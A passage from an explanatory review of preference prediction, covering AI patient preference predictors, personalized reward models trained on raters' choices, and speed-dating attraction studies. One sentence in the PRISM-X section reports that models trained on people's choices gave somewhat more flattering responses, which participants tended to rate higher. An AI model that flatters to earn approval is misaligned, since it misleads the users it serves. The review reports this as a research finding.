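| Accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | Yes, 59.1% | 40.9% | 30.4% |

Partners could answer "I have no idea", which counts as neither right nor wrong here and may make them look better than they were on the last two questions, the contested ones. On the first question, 81.3 percent guessed correctly and about 10 percent said they had no idea. Partners averaged 1.9 correct guesses out of three, which implies that on the last two questions they were right about 54 percent of the time, were wrong 29 percent of the time and had no idea 17 percent of the time. If those with no idea had tossed a coin, partners would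 have been right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the most common answers.

More than 80 percent of these people believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt surest averaged only about half a correct guess more than those who said they knew little, so a doctor shouldn't treat a husband's confidence about what his wife would want as settling the matter.

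### From population surveys to a digital twin

If a rule for the whole public can match relatives, one that takes account of age, religion or past illness might beat them. This is the idea behind the Patient Preference Predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler set out in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, the predictor would work like this:

1. Survey a large number of people about their background, health, values and experience of illness, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations.
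2. Find out which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient loses capacity, enter her characteristics and medical situation.
4. Report the estimated probability that she would want the treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a highly educated, 70-year-old Native American man with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 percent of similar men would refuse antibiotics, that is strong evidence that he would too, but following that prediction for every such man would go against the wishes of one in ten.

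Rid and Wendler considered three ways to use a prediction of what the patient would want. It could inform the discussion between the doctors and the surrogate, serve as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override. The case for a default depends on how strongly the prediction favors one option, and a prediction of 55 percent gives a family very little reason to defer to it.

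In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose predicting a patient's preferences using evidence from the patient instead of facts about similar people. Their opening example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might indicate that most young women like her would not, while the personalized version, or P4, might predict from her own writing that she would.

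To build a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as medical records, emails and social-media posts. They could add her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or her choices in games designed to reveal how she weighs survival against disability. They could also train the model more times on her medical data than on, say, her shopping history, because the medical data is more relevant. When a decision arose, staff would describe it to the model and ask what she would want. Earp and colleagues also want the P4 to estimate how sure she would be, how strongly she would feel and how much say she would want her family to have.

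The two proposals can be combined. One version of the P4 would start with a model trained on population surveys, so that it could still make reasonable predictions on matters the patient's own text didn't cover.

### What researchers have tested

Starke and colleagues (2025) report the main empirical test in *Machine Learning–Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They built three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if her heart or breathing stopped, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey of health and aging from which Meier and colleagues also drew their couples. One model used demographic facts, one used information likely to be in medical records, and one added richer data about the person's preferences. Tested on people left out of training, the models were up to 70.6 percent accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

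That is the best evidence so far that an algorithm can predict a patient's treatment wishes better than the person closest to her. But 63.3 percent of the respondents in Meier and colleagues' couples study wanted resuscitation, as did 65.2 percent in another analysis of the survey. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 63 to 65 percent of the time, which is five to seven points below the best model. The model's lead over partners depends heavily on whether "I have no idea" counts as an error. The result also concerns a single question, while the older review covered 151 scenarios, so comparing the model's 70.6 percent with the review's 68 percent is weak evidence of who predicts better.

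*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) calls this work a preliminary, P4-like prototype that uses different methods. The prototype is closer to Rid and Wendler's idea because it learns to predict a person's answer from other people's answers to the same question. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed a detailed prototype of the P4 or formally tested one.

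Earp and colleagues expect it to work because of evidence from related tasks. Language models fine-tuned on the work of particular philosophers have convincingly imitated their style and arguments, but this doesn't show that a model can predict whether someone would want a ventilator. Earp and colleagues also cite the 85 percent figure from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, but that was normalized accuracy. The interview twins predicted attitudes less accurately than facts, and a wish to refuse treatment seems more like an attitude.

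A few experiments have tested language models directly on medical choices. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a test in which GPT-4 was given some of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and predicted the others. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real people's choices, so the test can't show how well the model would predict a real patient's choices.

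In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore trained AI agents to speak for them in decisions about future care. Agreement between people and their agents reached 86.7 percent, but Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, told Asia Research News (*Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*) that he would not treat this as a measure of success. An agent might have captured the person's values, or it might just tend to agree. In about 12 percent of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant was persuaded by its reasoning. A proper test of prediction would record the agent's answer before the person chose and keep it hidden from them.

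### The patient's reasons

Suppose a woman would refuse dialysis because she watched her father go through years of it. A population-based algorithm also predicts that she would refuse, because most women of her age and education would. Several philosophers object that relying on this prediction doesn't respect her autonomy, even though it is correct, because it rests on facts she would have considered irrelevant. On the strongest version of this view, anyone deciding for her should use only reasons and evidence she would have taken into account.

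The personalized predictor is largely a reply to this objection, since it would learn from what she wrote about her father. Critics answer that a language model works by statistical association and can't understand her reasons the way someone who shared her life can. Earp and colleagues respond that whether it can understand them depends on what "understand" means, and that patients don't always form preferences by reasoning.

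A model fine-tuned on a woman's emails might give the same answer without them, as the demographic twins in Park and colleagues' study usually did. Its prediction would then be called personal but reflect her values no more than the population-based one does. Developers could check for this, as Park and colleagues did, by asking the model the same questions without her data.

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when nothing better is available, but they would put a patient's explicit directive first because it is more direct evidence of what she wanted. They also argue that a directive is a decision, and that making decisions about her own body is part of a patient's autonomy. If she signs a form refusing ventilation, doctors should follow it because she made that decision, not because it helps them guess what she would want.

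Supporters of the P4 agree with this ranking, so the remaining dispute is mainly about where to focus effort. Funer and Hempeler would put more of it into helping people write directives. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion to use the P4 for that purpose. It would draft a directive for the person to correct and approve while she still can, so that the final version is her own choice. The Singapore participants who changed their minds illustrate the risk that a person will adopt a fluent draft's position as her own.

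People may also care how others reach decisions about them. In a survey reported in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9 percent of 1,169 respondents said they would want a predictor included in the decision process if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent would not. These differing answers support asking people in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier suggested that a directive could let people choose between a relative's judgment and the statistical prediction.

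Surrogates are more protective of their role. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than her preferences, so greater accuracy would not make it useful to them.

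### Healthy people's answers about illness

Every accuracy figure above measures how well predictions match people's answers to hypothetical questions. A healthy woman who says what she would want after a severe stroke is herself making a prediction. Such predictions are often less accurate than base rates, but researchers treat hers as the correct answer.

A patient's stated treatment preference may also rest on a factual mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, asked 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over how likely a 70-year-old is to survive to hospital discharge after resuscitation outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8 percent, but only 9.3 percent of respondents picked the correct range, 0 to 25 percent. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse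 resuscitation for themselves, after adjustment for factors such as age and health.

People who know the odds may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. But in earlier studies that told patients the odds before asking, most declined. So a model trained on the Swiss answers could be predicting a preference that many people would drop after a short talk with a doctor. The survey's wording may also have pushed respondents toward "yes", because the question didn't mention comfort care as the alternative.

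Developers could address both problems by explaining the odds and alternatives before collecting the answers, but they would still have to decide what to predict. A BMJ blog describes a working group that set out to build a resuscitation predictor and got stuck deciding whether to train it on the instruction in the patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted. The instruction on file is easy to find, but it may reflect the doctor's view more than the patient's.

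No one can fully validate these predictions. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies can't say whether the decision was right, and one who recovers may have changed because of her illness. They recommend comparing all the methods on the same hypothetical questions, and also studying people who are close to losing capacity, who can state their wishes shortly beforehand and sometimes again after recovery.

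Such studies would also show how far wishes shift as people fall ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable but about 30 percent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. To see what that could do to a predictor, suppose it matches 71 percent of people's present answers to a yes-or-no question, and 30 percent of them later switch, whether or not the prediction was right. It will then match their later wishes

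0.71 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.58

or 58 percent of the time. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since people who waver could be the ones whom the predictor had already got wrong. By comparison, a directive recording everyone's earlier answer would match 70 percent of the later wishes.

Changing wishes are a problem for relatives and directives too, as defenders of these models usually reply, but the problem is not equally serious for all three. A husband who has spent the last month at his wife's bedside may have heard her change her mind, whereas a model trained on ten years of her emails will have learned mostly from those she wrote when she was well.

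### Who bears the errors

An overall accuracy figure can hide very poor predictions for a minority of patients. Suppose 80 percent of patients belong to a group in which 75 percent would refuse a treatment, and the other 20 percent to a group in which only 35 percent would. Predicting "refuse" for everyone is right 67 percent of the time, about as often as surrogates were in the review. But it is wrong for 65 percent of the smaller group, who would be left to die even though they wanted treatment.

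Taking group membership into account raises overall accuracy to 73 percent, but the predictor then gets every refuser in the smaller group wrong, because it predicts that they want what most of their group wants. Critics object to both outcomes, and many dislike demographic prediction in any form because of the second. If the predictor reported a probability instead of a yes or no, a family would at least know that a third of similar patients disagree.

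*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) explains that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients, which can make predictions for them worse. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects both mistrust of medicine and cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on those orders can't distinguish patients who want every possible treatment from those who don't trust the hospital to stop treatment at the right time.

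A model built from the patient's own data should do better, but only if there is enough of it. A P4 would have little data on someone who rarely writes online and has seldom seen a doctor, so its predictions for her would rely on what other people want. Some of the surrogates interviewed about predictors worried that hospitals would use the predictors to deny expensive care. Accuracy studies can't rule this out, because a hospital could consult an accurate predictor only when treatment is expensive, and follow it only when it predicts that the patient would refuse.

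## Reward models fitted to individual raters

AI companies can collect real choices by showing users two responses to a question and asking which they prefer, whereas researchers who predict treatment wishes have to ask people about decisions that most of them will never face. The companies use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the assistant to write responses that score highly.

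Most reward models give a response the same score for every user, while a personalized reward model scores it for one user. On real people's choices, personalized models have been at most slightly more accurate than shared ones. In the most direct test, a model fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a model fitted to someone else.

### From a choice to a score

The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

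chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 0.8 higher than B, the chance that a rater picks A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8), or 69 percent. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the negative log-likelihood, the error measure also used in the tests of Centaur, summed over all the choices. A choice of A adds 0.37 to this total and a choice of B adds 1.17, so training raises the score of whatever raters tend to pick. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0 (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*).

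They also describe how a shared model fails when tastes conflict. If half of the users prefer detailed responses and half prefer concise ones, the model can do no better than give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred, which doesn't match any user's taste. If one group is larger, the model predicts that group's choice for everyone, as the modal answer does.

A personalized model adds a term for the user:

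chance that this user prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(shared margin + personal term))

Suppose A is the more detailed response and the shared margin is 0.8, but Tomas dislikes long responses and his personal term is −1.2. The sum is −0.4, so his chance of preferring A is 40 percent and the model predicts that he will choose B. A personal term of −0.5 would have lowered the chance from 69 to 57 percent, and the model would still have predicted A. Most studies report the share of choices predicted correctly, which small adjustments like this don't affect.

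### Where the personal term comes from

Researchers have tried four main ways of working out the personal term from a user's past choices:

- A user vector. Each user has a few weights, which the model multiplies by features of the responses. If A is one unit longer and one unit warmer than B, weights of −1.5 for length and +0.3 for warmth give Tomas his −1.2. In practice, training finds the features, and they have no names. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also train the starting weights so that a few choices are enough to adjust them to a new user.
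- A latent variable. Poddar and colleagues' method, VPL, passes a few of the user's choices through a network that estimates a set of numbers describing her, along with how uncertain they are. The reward model uses these numbers when it scores a response, so a new user doesn't require any retraining.
- A mixture of prototypes. *PAL* (2024) represents each user's ideal response as a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, such as 70 percent of one and 30 percent of another. The model predicts that she will choose whichever response is closer to her ideal.
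- A written persona. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess the reasons for a user's choices and keep the reasoning that led to correct predictions. The language model then writes a description of her, which goes into the prompt of the model that judges the responses, usually with some of her past choices.

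A single choice reveals little about a rater's preferences, which is a problem for all of these methods. If Tomas picks a response that is shorter, friendlier and closer to his politics than the other, any of those differences could be the reason.

### Invented users and real ones

Personalization works well on simulated users designed to disagree. In one of Poddar and colleagues' tests, one simulated user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the two agreed. VPL predicted 75 percent of the choices correctly. A shared model predicted 50 percent, the most it could achieve because the users disagreed on every remaining pair. The test shows that VPL can detect large differences in taste, but it doesn't show that real users differ this much.

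Ryan and colleagues tested several methods on real people's choices. Some came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. The rest came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses to their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects. The researchers kept data from 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users, and selected pairs of responses on which five AI judges had disagreed. All the results below use Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta.

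| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| Untrained judge with persona and past choices | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Shared reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Reward model with personas | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| Reward model with personas and past choices | 69.7 | 62.7 |

The personas helped a judge that had no training on other people's choices. Once a reward model had that training, adding them made no difference beyond the margin of error. (*P-GenRM* (2026), which proposes another personalized method, gives similar scores for the shared model, 67.2 percent on Arena and 63.3 percent on PRISM.)

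This comparison makes VPL and PAL look worse than they should, because the shared model was trained on the full datasets, including choices by people with too little data for personalization. Cai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting most methods from the same pretrained reward model. Besides PRISM, they used a dataset in which 40 annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, with either 100 or 150 choices per annotator for training.

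| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | PRISM | Reddit, 100 choices | Reddit, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| LoRe (a user vector) | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |

VPL scores about the same as the shared model in this test, so its much lower score in the other test was probably due to the training data. Cai and colleagues' method gains half a point on PRISM and about one point on Reddit. Their best published PRISM result is slightly higher, at 65.3 percent, but that version started from a newer reward model than the shared model did.

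They also report that their method predicted only 38 percent of choices correctly for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. This low figure could be largely due to chance. If every user had ten test choices and the method's true accuracy was 65 percent for each user, the worst-predicted tenth would still average about 37 percent.

### Two years later

Predicting old choices is only a substitute for what an assistant has to do, which is to write responses that the user will like. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years, and each of them talked with four AI models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Another was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM choices, and a third also had a vector learned from the participant's own choices. The last had a written description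 of the participant in its prompt. (The trained models learned from the choices directly, without a separate reward model.)

| | Share of first responses chosen as best | Average rating compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on everyone's choices, plus the user's vector | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
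| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's choices. The user's vector added about 1.5 points, but its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance when participants ranked the models after their conversations. The written descriptions seem to have done badly mainly because they led to shorter responses.

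Participants generally preferred longer responses. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being the favorite by about 1.6. The trained models wrote longer and somewhat more flattering responses, and participants tended to rate flattering responses higher. Training on everyone's choices evidently captured tastes that most participants shared.

Kirk and colleagues point out that a shared model can also adapt to people through their prompts. If people who ask about prayer tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer to questions about prayer. It would then suit an individual better without using any information about her beyond her prompt.

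### A user's own model against someone else's

A model fitted to Tomas's choices may predict them better than an off-the-shelf reward model only because, like many of the digital twins, it captures what people in general prefer. Researchers can test this by predicting his choices with a model fitted to another user. If that model predicts them equally well, his own model has captured nothing useful about him in particular.

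Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each user's weights in two:

user's weights = weights shared by everyone + user's own deviation

The model was fitted to 1,029 PRISM users and to 200 people from Community Alignment, a newer dataset with about 15,000 participants in five countries. These 200 people made a median of 225 choices each.

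On both datasets, a user's own model performed about as well for that user as another user's model did. The shared weights improved on the off-the-shelf reward model, raising accuracy on Community Alignment from 64 to 67 percent. But setting every user's deviation from them to zero changed that accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

One reason for caution is that the method penalizes large deviations, and the fitted models of different users ended up so similar that swapping them could hardly have changed the predictions. But the deviations also did not help when the researchers removed the penalty, or for the people with the most data, including 37 users with at least 250 choices.

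The method can detect individual tastes when they are strong enough. In a test with 60 invented users, a model fitted to a user predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points more accurately than a model fitted to someone else. The researchers also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, opposite for two groups of users. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so there was enough data per person to detect a preference of that kind.

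But the planted preference was simple, and the invented users were perfectly consistent. Real tastes may be weaker, or may depend on the subject in ways that a fixed set of weights can't represent. For example, someone might want blunt answers about her code but tactful ones about her marriage. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such preferences.

Ryan and colleagues made a similar comparison for personas. PRISM participants had written a few sentences about what they wanted from an AI model, and another language model judged whether these statements matched the personas. With the largest Llama model, 56 percent of personas matched their own user's statement, but 46 to 47 percent also matched the statement of a randomly chosen user. The personas contain some individual information, but much of what they describe would also fit other users.

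Some earlier results for personalized models looked far better because of a bug. In the code released with LoRe, the preferred response appeared as ordinary text, while the rejected one appeared as a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent. They say private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the bug affected the published figures.

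### How many choices are enough?

Ryan and colleagues found that the untrained judge improved by about 0.8 points with each additional choice from an Arena user, up to 15, and that five choices were enough to beat the same judge without personal data. But they tested each number of choices only on users who had made at least that many, so some of the improvement may have come from a change in the users, if people who use the site more are easier to predict.

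Eldagla and colleagues kept the users the same. They fitted the shared weights to 140 people from Community Alignment, then used a few choices from each of 60 new people to estimate how that person deviated from the shared weights.

| Choices from the new user | Shared weights only | With the user's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

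Personalizing the model never improved its predictions, and with five or ten choices from a user it probably made them slightly worse, because the model treated chance features of those choices as the user's taste.

These studies don't establish how many choices a personalized model needs before it reliably beats a good shared one. Cai and colleagues found a small gain on Reddit using 100 or more choices per person for training and 50 for each new user, but in Eldagla and colleagues' study more than 200 were not enough. Commercial assistants may have hundreds of conversations with one user, but most of these contain no direct comparison between two responses.

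### Pairs written from a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by Ma, Gao and colleagues, reports a higher best score, 75.94 percent, on a different kind of test. Its 2,830 questions come from an existing dataset. Each is from a different user and has a rubric listing what a good answer for that user should cover. For each question, Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another written to avoid it. The benchmark counts the response that followed the rubric as the user's preference, although the user never compared the two.

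| Percentage of pairs judged correctly | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Classifier using only common function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

The best score is for one of the three subject areas. Over all the pairs, Gemini 3 Flash averages about 75 percent without the user's profile, which consists of ten earlier posts. The score therefore mainly measures how often a generally good response is also the one that follows the rubric. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the rubric for a question about a problem at work included talking to the supervisor, which a sensible adviser would recommend to almost anyone.

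The researchers intended the two responses to be equally good apart from the rubric, but human evaluators rated the rejected ones 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The responses also differed in style. A simple classifier that used only words like "the" and "of" got 61 to 65 percent right, more than several of the personalized models. It had an advantage because it trained on the benchmark's own responses, while the personalized models trained on data from Chatbot Arena.

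Ma and colleagues also had only one question per user and no past choices, so they had to adapt methods such as VPL, which normally learns about a user from several of her choices. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how the methods would perform as designed.

General reward models became less accurate when the researchers put the user's earlier posts directly into the prompt, probably because their training had not included such material. The researchers then trained a "planner" to guess the rubric from the posts and the question. With this guess, the reward models generally regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it. But the planner had learned from thousands of other rubrics, so it may have guessed what people asking that kind of question usually want. Giving it a different user's posts would show how much its guesses depend on whose posts it sees.

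Adding a profile improved 12 of the personalized models' 15 scores with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 5 of 15 with a smaller Llama model. The smaller model was often more accurate to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

Gemini's near-perfect score with the rubric shows that the pairs follow the rubrics closely, which is expected because Gemini also wrote the responses from them. Users might still choose the rubric's response less than 98 percent of the time.

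### Would the raters choose the same response again?

How far a model can improve on 65 percent accuracy for real choices depends on how consistently people choose, as it does for survey answers. If all raters were equally inconsistent on every pair and repeated only 60 percent of their choices when asked again, the best possible model would be right only 72 percent of the time, so a model at 65 percent would already be close to the limit.

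None of the studies above reports how often its raters made the same choice when they saw the same pair again. Kirk and colleagues come closest, because their participants both rated and ranked the four models in the same session, after talking with them. The highest-rated model was also ranked first 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, so people often named a different favorite when the question took a different form. This figure measures agreement between two kinds of question about whole conversations, not how consistently people choose between the same two responses.

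Retesting participants on the same pairs would show how much of the remaining error is noise, but not how much of the rest is individual taste. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so different people generally judged different responses. If a model wrongly predicts that a participant will like a response, the participant may have unusual taste, or nearly everyone may dislike the response. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need several people to judge the same pairs at least twice each.

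## Romantic attraction and relationship satisfaction

Speed dating lets researchers separate individual taste from general popularity, because everyone at an event meets and rates many of the same people.

Models using questionnaires that people filled in before the event could predict to some extent who would be popular and who would tend to like others. They couldn't predict who would especially like whom, which many dating services claim to do. In established couples, models have predicted how satisfied people currently are, but could hardly predict whether their satisfaction would rise or fall.

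### Three parts of attraction

Suppose three men each meet the same three women and rate their desire for them from 1 to 9.

| | Faye | Gita | Iris | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Bilal | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Carl | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Her average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Psychologists split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect

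The actor effect is how much the rater desires people in general, compared with other raters (+1 for Adam, −1 for Carl). The partner effect is how much raters desire the person rated, compared with the other people rated (+1 for Faye, −1 for Iris). The relationship effect is how much more or less the rater desires this particular person than the other two effects predict. Bilal is an average rater and Iris is the least popular woman, so we would expect him to give her a 4. He gives her a 6, so the relationship effect is +2.

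Actor, partner and relationship variance measure how much variation in the ratings comes from each effect. The partner effect corresponds to the item mean in the digital twin studies, the actor effect to a person's general tendency, and the relationship effect to the person-by-item signal.

A dating service needs to predict the relationship effect. If it knew only the actor effects, it would know that Carl is hard to please, but not whom he should meet. With only the partner effects, it would recommend Faye to all three men, including Bilal, who liked her least.

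### Predicting desire before people meet

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) tried to predict all three effects for two groups of undergraduates, 163 who went speed dating in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One or two weeks beforehand, the students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, attractiveness and ideal partner. The researchers used 182 measures from the first group and 112 from the second. Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates. After each one, they rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes to them.

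The researchers used random forests, which average the predictions of thousands of decision trees. They trained each tree on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. The method suits matchmaking because it can detect combinations of traits that nobody specified in advance. For example, it could detect that outgoing people appeal mainly to those with low self-esteem.

They scored the predictions by

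share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the outcome)

Predicting the average for everyone scores zero, and a model that does worse than that has a negative score.

| Type of desire | Share of variance in ratings | Explained, 2005 group | Explained, 2007 group | Correlation when trained on 2005 and tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 12 to 14% | 15 to 18% | 5 to 10% | 0.19 |
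| Partner | 23 to 26% | 20 to 22% | 18 to 27% | 0.26 |
| Relationship (men's for women) | 35 to 36% | −5 to 0% | −3 to −1% | −0.06 |
| Relationship (women's for men) | 31 to 32% | −2 to 1% | −3% | 0.02 |

The ranges for variance explained cover different ways of choosing which measures to keep. (The abstract of *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* gives slightly wider ranges, 4 to 18 percent for actor variance and 7 to 27 percent for partner variance.) The remaining 27 to 32 percent of the variance in ratings was error.

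Relationship variance was the largest of the three parts, yet the models could not predict it. Most did worse than predicting the same value for every couple. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*, Joel had expected more than 100 predictors to explain at least some of it.

The successful predictions depended partly on people's self-knowledge. Students who expected to be choosy generally were, and those who rated themselves as physically attractive were more popular with their dates.

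### Why the models may have failed

The method was probably not the problem. When Joel and colleagues created artificial data in which desire depended on combinations of two people's traits, random forests detected those combinations. The forests also explained 16 to 29 percent of the relationship variance in the real data when given people's reports from right after each date, especially of how much chemistry they had felt. That is a much easier task, though, because chemistry is close to desire.

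Noise is a more serious concern, since four minutes is a short time to judge anyone. The researchers estimated the reliability of the relationship scores at 0.82 to 0.85, which would leave plenty for a model to predict. But these figures measure agreement among answers to three questions asked at the same time. If a man was briefly in a good mood, all three of his answers might be higher, and his mood would look like a special liking for the woman he had just met.

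Later behavior provides better evidence that relationship effects are real. The University of Toronto's *First impressions* describes a study of more than 6,600 speed dates in which general desirability mattered most, followed closely by one person's unique liking for another. Both helped predict whether people later messaged each other or went on a date, which a passing mood would be unlikely to predict.

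The samples may also have been too small. With 181 measures for each person in the 2005 group, there are

181 × 181 = 32,761

ways to pair one of his traits with one of hers, but the researchers had only 958 dates from which to learn which pairs mattered. They could have found a few strong combinations, but not thousands of weak ones. Joel and colleagues suggest that researchers might need many thousands of participants, as they do when looking for the small effects of individual genes.

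The students were also very similar. In a more varied group, a model could probably predict that a 20-year-old would prefer another 20-year-old to a 40-year-old. That would count as relationship variance, but dating services can already learn this by asking users what age range they want.

The two remaining explanations are that the questionnaires left out important facts about the students, or that attraction arises when two people meet. If the second is correct, even complete information about each person separately could fail to predict their attraction, because it would not show how they would interact, such as whether one would laugh at the other's joke.

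Some evidence suggests that small events during a date matter. *Enhancing Impression Change Prediction in Speed Dating Simulations Based on Speakers' Personalities* (2025) analyzed 50 Japanese speed dates. Participants reviewed their conversations and marked when their feelings about the other person had changed. Of about 15,000 utterances, 287 made them like the speaker more and 155 made them like the speaker less. Participants marked no change for the other 97 percent. If a few remarks decide how much people like each other, a model would have to predict those remarks. But only ten participants did the marking, and they had to answer 13 questions about each change, so they may have skipped small ones.

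In one experiment, researchers used AI to subtly enhance people's smiles during video dates, and this increased attraction (Science News, *Smiles tweaked by AI can boost attraction, a speed-dating study shows*). This shows that attraction isn't fixed before the conversation starts. But a better smile may make someone more attractive to everybody, which would be a partner effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about why one person particularly likes another.

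### Seven months of getting acquainted

Perhaps traits matter more once people have had time to get to know each other. In *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023) followed 208 single first-year students from October to April. Every three weeks, each student named the two people who interested them most and also rated everyone they had named before. This produced 7,179 reports about 1,065 potential partners.

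The researchers had 159 measures of each student and 30 measures of the student's opinions about each potential partner, such as how exciting that person seemed. The table shows the variance explained in one of their stricter analyses, in which they used 80 percent of the data to select the useful measures and tested them on the remaining 20 percent.

| Information used | Interest when first named | Interest at last report | Change in interest |
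|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own traits | 3% | −1% | −12% |
| Opinions of the potential partner | 31% | −1% | −4% |
| Both | 32% | 4% | −4% |

Other versions of the analysis gave somewhat higher figures, but never above 10 percent for the last report or 2.4 percent for the change in interest. Opinions predicted interest well only when students gave both at the same time, and calling someone attractive and exciting is already close to expressing interest in that person.

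If certain kinds of people are drawn to certain kinds of partners, adding the students' traits to their opinions should have improved the predictions. It improved predictions of students' first, highest and last interest ratings by about three percentage points on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant in any test. Eastwick and colleagues also tested directly whether students were more interested in people who matched their stated ideals, and found no evidence that they were.

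This makes it less likely that the speed-dating models failed only because the dates were so short. But the potential partners never filled in a questionnaire, so the study could test combinations of a student's traits with her opinions of a partner, but not combinations of both people's own traits.

The students' interest also fell quickly, by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale in the three weeks after they first named someone. Some decline was to be expected, because the students named people when their interest was high. Only 112 of the 1,065 people they named became even casual dating partners.

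### Language models as matchmakers

Language models can use information that a questionnaire leaves out, such as what people say on a date. Digital Watch's *Researchers find AI matches human judgement in dating* describes a study in which ChatGPT read transcripts of 964 speed dates and predicted whether each pair would exchange contact information. ChatGPT did about as well as human judges.

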